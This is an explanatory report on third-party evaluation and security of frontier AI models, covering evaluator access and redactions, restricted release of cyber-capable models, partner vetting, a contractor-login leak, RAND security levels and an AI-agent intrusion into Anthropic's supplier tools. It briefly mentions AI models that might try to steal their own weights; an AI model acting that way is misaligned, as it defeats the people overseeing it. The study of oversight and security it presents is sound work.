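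Under the recommended controls for this cell, the developer should require a second proof of identity at login, issue hardware security keys and give each tester access only to what the test requires (least privilege). The developer should also assess the tester's security before granting access. The developer and the tester share responsibility for security training, monitoring for unusual activity and a contract that obliges them to report a breach. Credentials that expire automatically also help, because a key stolen after the test no longer works. An outsider with access to the contract and the login settings could check most of these controls.

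The matrix's ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and most of the real examples come from settings other than third-party testing. Google supported the project, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. A larger limitation is that the matrix covers only the dangers of granting access, not what testers might miss without it. Since every kind of access carries some risk, a developer could cite the matrix to refuse almost any request, even though Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions.

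They also want companies, testers and governments to agree on terms, which are currently used inconsistently. They adopt the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues but count fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, as grey-box access, whereas Charnock and colleagues include it in white-box access. Two companies could therefore both promise grey-box access and offer quite different things.

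In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testing groups, published AEF-1, a checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations (listed on Transluce's *Governance* page). One condition is that testers have "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics under test. Hurel and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient access" undefined, so outsiders still have no agreed way to judge whether a company gave its testers enough.

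### Who pays, chooses, publishes and edits

A tester who sees everything may still have reasons to write a gentle report. These are usually in the contract, and the most obvious is money. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven weeks of work, although it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. Few testers could afford to work unpaid, but METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

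Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, and is also bringing the firm's evaluators into the company. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Several developers could pay into a pooled fund and someone else could assign the testers, so that no tester would depend on the company it was judging.

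Developers currently choose their own testers, so a company could stop inviting one that criticised it, and a tester who foresaw this might hold back. Criticism does not always end a tester's access, however. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Three months later METR began its eleven weeks inside the company. But METR is well known and well funded, and a smaller group might not feel as free to criticise.

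The right to publish matters because a company can otherwise hide a bad result. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about the control of AI agents. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version.

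A company that cannot block a report may still be able to cut parts of it. Readers can't see what is missing, so they depend on the tester to describe the cuts. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions and wrote that none had affected the conclusions. They included details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four of which the company had labelled as protecting intellectual property. One of the four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that disclosing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat and added little to the public's understanding of the risk.

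### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

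Anthropic says in the statement that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can read that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. The company writes that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Being paid by Anthropic would not necessarily make a firm as large as Accenture dependent, but the risk of dependence explains why Anthropic would prefer another source of money.

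EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the team's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. According to the same report, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

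These are strong terms by the standards of the field. A week after the announcement, Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. In September, before the company published the terms, Gyges had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would not provide it. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it and can take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

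Anthropic compares its scheme with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners have access similar to METR's but more power. A bank cannot remove them, and they work for a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only publish its findings.

Two reports METR published on November 5 give a first idea of how useful this access is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though figures near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already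 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers cannot check METR's opinion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and included a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might read it differently, but no one outside the arrangement can see it.

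For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories announced in October allow. The work began in August, so it may have followed older terms. METR's next reports should show whether less of the evidence is redacted under the narrower categories.

Other developers face pressure to follow. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators, amid doubts about their independence and the state of the science. In September more than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed an AI Evaluator Forum open letter calling on all frontier companies to embed independent evaluators. Tests that only embedded staff can run are hard for others to repeat, and Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable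 tests matter as well as access.

### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Most researchers have no contract with a developer. They can test the products on sale, but a company may suspend their accounts or threaten to sue if they break its terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall found that those terms often restrict benchmarking. These limits matter most for testing safeguards, since researchers can hardly test whether a model resists harmful requests without sending it some.

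A safe harbour would protect researchers who test a model in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection of this kind and that company policies often discouraged outside testing. It urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority. Hurel and colleagues include safe-harbour clauses in their recommended contracts, but these would cover only testers the developer had already approved.

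It is hard to decide who counts as acting in good faith. An attacker caught with a working jailbreak could claim to be a researcher, so companies have reason to set conditions. But if the company alone judges whether a researcher met them, the protection is weakest for the critics who need it most. Publishing the conditions and having an outside body settle disputes would make the promise easier to check.

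Even a protected researcher may not know whom to warn about a flaw. A speaker at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* pointed out that a flaw in a model offered through an API affects the developer and every company that has built a product on the model, and wanted clearer norms for such cases. Hurel and colleagues suggest adapting software security's long-standing procedures for coordinated disclosure to AI evaluation. Under these procedures, the person who finds a flaw gives those responsible time to fix it before making it public.

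## Restricted release and the duties of partners

In a restricted release, the developer gives a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, only to users it has approved. Its partners are these users and the contractors that handle its models or systems. Outside testers get special access to judge a model, but banks, hospitals and security firms may want similar access to use it, for instance to find holes in their own software before criminals do. An attacker could reach the model through any partner's accounts, so keeping access restricted depends on how the developer chooses its partners and on what they do afterwards.

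### One model, two sets of safeguards

A developer can serve partners and ordinary customers with the same model by varying the filters on requests and answers according to the account. An approved security team might then get a working attack to use against its own test server, while an ordinary customer who sends the same request gets a refusal. The developer can end a partner's access by changing a setting. This works only while the developer controls the machines that run the model, which rules out open-weight models.

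Anthropic began with stricter limits on access. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model for defence. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations.

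In June Anthropic split the line in two, releasing Claude Fable 5 to the general public, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable scored only slightly lower than Mythos on one set of scientific tasks (74.6% against 75.3%), and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

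### One applicant's route

A twelve-person firm might do penetration testing, in which clients pay it to break into their networks and report the weak points. Claude's public versions block some of this work, but the firm can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the programme's rules as of early December 2026.

The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers tasks such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. The firm needs Red Team Access, which is only for organisations and adds authorised break-ins and the writing of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks.

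One of the firm's administrators applies on its behalf through an online portal. The administrator shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm also describes its work and gives evidence that it does that work. A recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw, or accreditation from a testing body such as CREST, would be enough. A smaller firm with neither can show that it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services, employs two certified testers and has a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic asks for links to public registries where possible and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually won't be enough. An outsider who knew the firm's name could repeat many of these checks.

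The firm must also attest that it has security controls including phishing-resistant logins, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Anthropic relies on the firm's word for this, and Anthropic's published rules mention no inspection.

Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it can use that tier while it waits. With Red Team Access, it may give up to 75 people access to the model, all from the team named in its application. Every tier bans some activities outright, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

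Approval still covers only the firm's own systems, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval, for a "managed service". The firm's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client receives a finished report without sending the model any requests. An officer of the company has to sign off on the arrangement.

Software enforces some of these limits, but not the background checks. If the firm goes over its 75 users on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it is back under the limit. A workspace also stays inactive until its login settings meet the tier's rules.

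Anthropic also keeps the firm's requests and the model's answers so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, it keeps them for 30 days by default. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people can review the flags. Some customers are exempt from this storage. Anthropic plans to run automated monitoring on records that these customers keep in their own cloud, but that system is not yet generally available. Until it is, Anthropic may have no transcript to examine if an exempt customer's misuse is discovered a week after it happens.

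Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its "sole discretion", if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days, but the rules provide no appeal to anyone outside the company. The rules are detailed enough for an outsider to judge whether a firm looks eligible, but they don't require Anthropic to publish whom it accepted or refused, so nobody outside can tell whether it applies them evenly.

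### Who chooses the partners

Project Glasswing had no such public checklist. Anthropic chose the partners, and the main reason it published was their importance to software that huge numbers of people depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June, from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement did not describe. It also did not name the partners, so outsiders could not test the estimate.

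These early choices still matter because Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models, according to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Anyone else who wants that tier goes through an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government. The same version lists reasons for refusing applicants, such as a risk that someone could compel them to hand over access, or a business that mainly serves armies, intelligence services or the police. These are reasonable concerns, but they leave Anthropic a lot of room for judgement.

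OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who could prove they were defenders. By late November the application form carried the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* lists two requirements for joining: an accurate and complete form and a willingness to answer further questions. Meeting these requirements only gets an applicant considered. OpenAI alone decides whom to admit, and outsiders can infer little from the requirements about whom it will choose.

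In June the US government temporarily took over the decision about who could have access. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department acted after Amazon raised concerns about jailbreaks and, in the administration's view, Anthropic failed to respond seriously. (Amazon's cloud business was a Glasswing launch partner.) Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the seriousness of the problem, saying the company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known flaws, all of which other public models could also find.

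Two weeks later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to his letter to use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 companies and institutions were to regain access, but Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, noted that it was unclear which ones. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

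The executive order of June 2 provides a more regular procedure on paper. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to a covered frontier model. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond its stated aims of secure innovation and better protection of critical infrastructure, and it sets no duties for them in return. It does call for protections against leaks, cyberattacks and untrustworthy insiders when the government itself receives a model.

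The order's trusted partners are the hardest of these groups to check because the government has refused to release their names or the framework it uses to clear them. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbyist Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, reports a fear in the industry that the voluntary system will become mandatory. If it did, a company might need the government to approve each early customer, under criteria the company could not cite in an appeal.

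### Incumbents and newcomers

Critics of restricted release worry that it helps companies that are already large. The Glasswing launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. The partners had a Mythos model in April, but a rival security firm outside Glasswing could not apply for one through the verification programme until October. In October, start-ups that wanted to build a product on the model could still only register their interest. By December, Anthropic was taking applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model, but not for products that let customers write their own requests.

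When a government draws up the list, political favour may also affect who is included. If an official can end a company's access at any time, the company has a reason not to criticise that official.

Defenders of the approach reply that somebody has to go first, and that the makers of the most widely used software are the best place to start. A small clinic can benefit without using Mythos itself, because a repair to its operating system arrives as an ordinary update. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Access has also spread beyond big companies. Independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access, and the June order tells the US cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate. The head start should also be short, since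 Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

This is a good argument for giving early access to the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on other people's machines everywhere, but a weaker one for giving it to a company that would mainly gain a better product to sell. The benefit to the clinic also depends on repairs, and Anthropic itself describes checking, disclosing and fixing flaws as the bottleneck. Most importantly, the argument doesn't require the criteria for choosing partners to be secret. Public criteria based on what an organisation does, which Liu proposes for the government's trusted partners, would let a newcomer argue that it deserves a place. Publishing every partner's name is riskier, since attackers would learn whose accounts to steal. An independent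 reviewer could read the list in confidence and publish the number of partners by size and sector.

### What partners owe

Three published sets of terms show what Anthropic and OpenAI demand: Anthropic's programme rules, OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber as of August 2026, and OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* (2025), which bind companies that provide OpenAI with goods, services or software.

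| Duty | Anthropic's verified users | OpenAI's trusted-access customers | OpenAI's suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Own systems only, unless Anthropic approves a service or product | Authorised defensive work by the customer's own staff | Not covered in these terms |
| Account security | Multi-factor login, with stricter rules in higher tiers | Approved accounts only, for staff with a valid need | Multi-factor login; cancel a leaver's login within one business day |
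| Staff vetting | Background checks in the two higher tiers | None stated | Background and identity checks |
| Passing access on | Separate approval for each service or product | Only with OpenAI's written consent | Subcontractors must accept safeguards at least as strict |
| Notice of misuse or a breach | No deadline stated | Immediately | Within 48 hours |
| Outside check | None required of every user | None stated | Independent audit every year; OpenAI may inspect records and premises |

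OpenAI's suppliers have the duties that are easiest to check. A payroll company that holds data for OpenAI must have a yearly audit, but these terms don't require one for a customer with access to OpenAI's best hacking tools. The customer's main contract may add duties. With customers, OpenAI relies more on the threat of consequences. It can demand more documents or cut off access without a refund. A customer that breaks the rules must also cover what OpenAI owes to anyone harmed, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. This gives a company with money to lose a strong incentive to comply, but it works only if someone discovers the misuse.

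Duties have to apply to everyone who gets access, or a partner could escape them by hiring someone else to do the work. OpenAI's suppliers must sign written agreements with their subcontractors and name the most critical ones on request. Anthropic's independent contractors need its written consent to bring in subcontractors. In Anthropic's verification programme, an organisation that relies on an outside testing firm cannot simply share its access, because the firm is supposed to apply for itself. Customers who apply through an intermediary take on the same duties. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* tells customers who apply through that coding tool that they are agreeing to Anthropic's terms, not Cursor's.

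OpenAI's extra terms for government work are even stricter. A defence contractor with this access may use it only for the approved government purpose. The contractor may not use it to protect its ordinary corporate network, build it into a commercial product or extend it to its own customers.

The published terms cover what partners should do with the flaws they find least of all. A partner may discover a flaw in software that thousands of other organisations also run, and until someone repairs it, those organisations are safer if they know about it and attackers don't. Glasswing's first terms limited what partners could tell outsiders. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others", as Quartz (2026) reports. The same day, Anthropic announced that it would let partners share information about threats with others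 who might be exposed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

Partners may now warn others, but neither company's published terms require them to. A bank that finds a flaw in shared software could fix its own copy and tell no one. A stricter standard might require it to tell the software's maintainers within a fixed number of days. The June order sets up a clearinghouse through which the government and companies can confirm flaws and coordinate repairs. It could receive such reports, but participation is voluntary.

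From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for Defense Access as well, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, which work for anyone who copies them.

### A leak through a contractor

Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, and was still using it regularly when the story appeared two weeks later. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it got in partly through the login of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's outside contractors, and it supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

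Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. It did not say whether it had noticed the intruders before the journalists called. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA did.

No amount of vetting of the Glasswing partners would have prevented this leak, because the login belonged to a contractor's employee. A rule against sharing accounts would not have been enough on its own, since someone willing to break a contract can break that rule too. A login that worked only on the contractor's own devices would have made sharing harder. Monitoring might have caught an evaluation account being used regularly for other purposes. Anthropic now requires organisation-controlled devices in its two higher tiers, but its public rules for customers don't show whether its own contractors must meet the same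 requirement.

### How card companies check shops

The payment card industry has a tested way to check duties that exist only in contracts. Shops that take cards handle numbers that thieves want, and Visa or Mastercard cannot visit every shop. In 2004 five card companies agreed on a common rulebook, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and they later founded a council to maintain it. Some governments refer to the standard in their laws, but most shops must follow it because of a chain of contracts. The card company binds the bank that processes a shop's payments, the bank binds the shop, and the shop must bind any service provider that handles card data for it.

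Larger shops face stricter checks. Visa expects a retailer with more than six million Visa payments a year to produce a detailed annual report, usually from an outside assessor trained and approved by the council. A small shop can normally assess itself with a questionnaire. Many shops also need an approved company to scan their internet-facing systems every three months. A shop has to list its service providers, get each one to accept its responsibilities in writing and check at least once a year that each still meets the standard. If a shop falls short, the card company can fine the shop's bank, which normally passes the fine on to the shop, and the shop can lose the right to take cards.

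AI developers could borrow most of this. A volunteer with Defense Access might fill in a questionnaire, while an approved assessor would confirm once a year that a firm with Red Team Access has background checks and device controls. With a shared rulebook, one assessment could serve Anthropic, OpenAI and any other developer. Anthropic already accepts an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as one kind of evidence from companies with their own testing teams, but the certificate doesn't show that a particular team has followed the rules for using Mythos.

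The comparison has limits. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and calculate the fraud losses, but nobody can recall an exploit once it has spread. The shop also chooses and pays its assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest found in outside testing of AI models. And an assessment describes a system only on the day it is assessed. In September 2013 assessors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with the card standard. Two months later attackers entered its network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took the details of about 40 million cards.

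## Securing model weights and company systems

Testing, restricted release and partner vetting depend on the developer controlling every copy of its model. A thief who copies the model weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot apply filters, record requests or close accounts. The refusals trained into the weights would still work at first, but the thief could train them away, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, someone who stole the weights of the public version would also have the restricted one.

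Stealing a model also avoids most of the expense of training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By then at least one leading model, and arguably a second, had leaked irretrievably. RAND cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

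### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. With the experts' help, they estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They used these estimates to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system's level depends on the strongest attacker it could probably withstand, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

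| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; access only for those who need it; regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; reviews of suppliers' security; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; suppliers as secure as the company; two independent layers of defence |
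| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are so large. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets only ten gigabytes a day leave the building. An attacker who had taken over every computer inside would still need 200 days to send the weights out, giving the security team that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hinder staff.

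They agreed on most of SL1 and SL2 but increasingly disagreed about the higher levels. On defending against the most capable attackers, opinions ranged from thinking SL3's measures would stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted a limit of a few dozen, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

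A strong defence in one area does not make up for a gap in another. A company that encrypts its weights and guards its data centre could still lose the weights if someone leaves a second copy on a poorly protected server. The levels apply to individual systems, so one company can keep its weights at SL3 and its sales records at SL1.

RAND's lists of measures date from 2024, and attackers have improved since. RAND listed large stocks of undiscovered software flaws as an advantage of states, but by April 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's first author, expects AI models to give poorly resourced attackers more and more power. A company that took every measure on the 2024 list for SL3 may therefore no longer be safe from the criminals that level is meant to stop.

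### Turning the top level into a specification

RAND described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, has since started work on a standard and published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. About 100 people work on the technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers. The draft credits OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer as contributors, though this does not mean that they endorse all of it.

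The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls, and sets out only what SL5 adds or changes. It assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the help of a state. It concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, so that by 2028 or 2029 developers could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

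Under the draft, a developer would train models and use them internally on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the machines that can read the weights. Each enclave would sit in a single building, run only code that the developer had tested and signed, and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Staff would carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. That would be a heavy demand on companies that are racing to build data centres.

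SL5 needs AI chips that do not exist yet. These chips must protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access to the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and makers of commercial chips do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They leave for a later version the measures against AI models that try to steal their own weights.

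The draft adapts the US intelligence community's rules for secure buildings, but it lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the buildings. A company could therefore meet every requirement without anyone outside the company confirming that it had.

Protecting the weights would still leave the methods behind them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), published in July, extends the five levels to the know-how that makes models better, and lists 44 ways to steal it. This know-how is scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a thief can pick some of it up from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. (The employee has pleaded not guilty.)

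### What developers claim about their security

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to protect unreleased model weights, but Wang and colleagues found less public evidence for this promise than for any other. However, METR compared twelve safety frameworks and found that protection of model weights was a common element. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends a RAND security level for several of its capability thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. The controls included two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on data leaving the systems that hold them.

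Outsiders can confirm very little of this. They can read a company's framework, look up its certificates and see whether it rewards people who report flaws, but they cannot check how many copies of the weights exist, how many people have access or how tightly the company limits outgoing data. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers' own computers and laptops sometimes still held weights. That would fail SL2, and outsiders cannot check whether a given company still allows it.

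A company's claim that nobody has ever stolen its weights is weak evidence that they are secure, at least against states. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates

Developers most often support their security claims with a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Both are better evidence than the company's word because an outside auditor examines real records, but neither was designed to show whether a determined thief could copy a model.

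In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. They might check that a manager approved access for each of 25 recent hires, and that the company closed the accounts of 25 people who left. The report lists the tests and any failures. Companies normally show it only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, and may publish a shorter version called SOC 3.

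An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate shows that a company has a working system for managing its security risks. The company decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks and chooses its controls. It compares them with a list of 93 in the standard and has to justify any it leaves out. A certifying body audits the company before issuing the certificate and at least once a year afterward. The certificate lasts three years.

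Both schemes let the company choose which systems are examined. A developer's SOC 2 report may cover the platform through which customers use its models but not the research cluster where staff train the next one. A reader has to find out whether the examination included the machines that hold the weights, and the public usually can't see enough to tell.

Neither scheme specifies an attacker. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one could stop only amateurs and the other could stop a criminal syndicate. The accountants in the example confirmed that managers approved access for new staff, but did not test whether someone with that access could steal the weights. RAND's measures for the upper levels refer to more demanding schemes. At SL3 they refer to NIST SP 800-171, which is for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and at SL4 to FedRAMP High, which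 is for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. SL4 also includes repeated attempts to steal the weights, which come much closer to testing whether a given attacker could succeed.

### What the EU's code requires

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice applies to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise to protect these models adequately against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release until they publish the weights or securely delete them. This duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

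Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. That minimum is close to the set of attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Under the code, a company has to plan for hostile states only if it expects one to attack.

The code then lists measures for reaching the goal. Signatories keep a register of every device and place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and limit which people and software can reach them. They also check the backgrounds of staff with access and test their own defences. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights the code's coverage of physical security and insider threats, which companies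 can easily neglect when they think of security as a software problem.

This is more precise than anything in the White House commitments, and an inspector with access could check the register against the machines. But ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy group, points out that what counts as an appropriate measure depends on the Security Goal, which the company writes. Signatories report their goal and measures to the EU's AI Office and explain how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove anything that would weaken its security.

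### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a start-up founded by four former staff members of the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems, under an Anthropic programme that invites researchers to find and report flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through software that other companies supply for administration, sales, personnel and IT.

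According to Cathedral's draft report, which The Washington Post reviewed, the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese account of the Post's story, adds that these systems held business contacts at some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or any model weights.

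Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to the suppliers' tools. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed repairs, and has found no sign that anyone else used the flaws.

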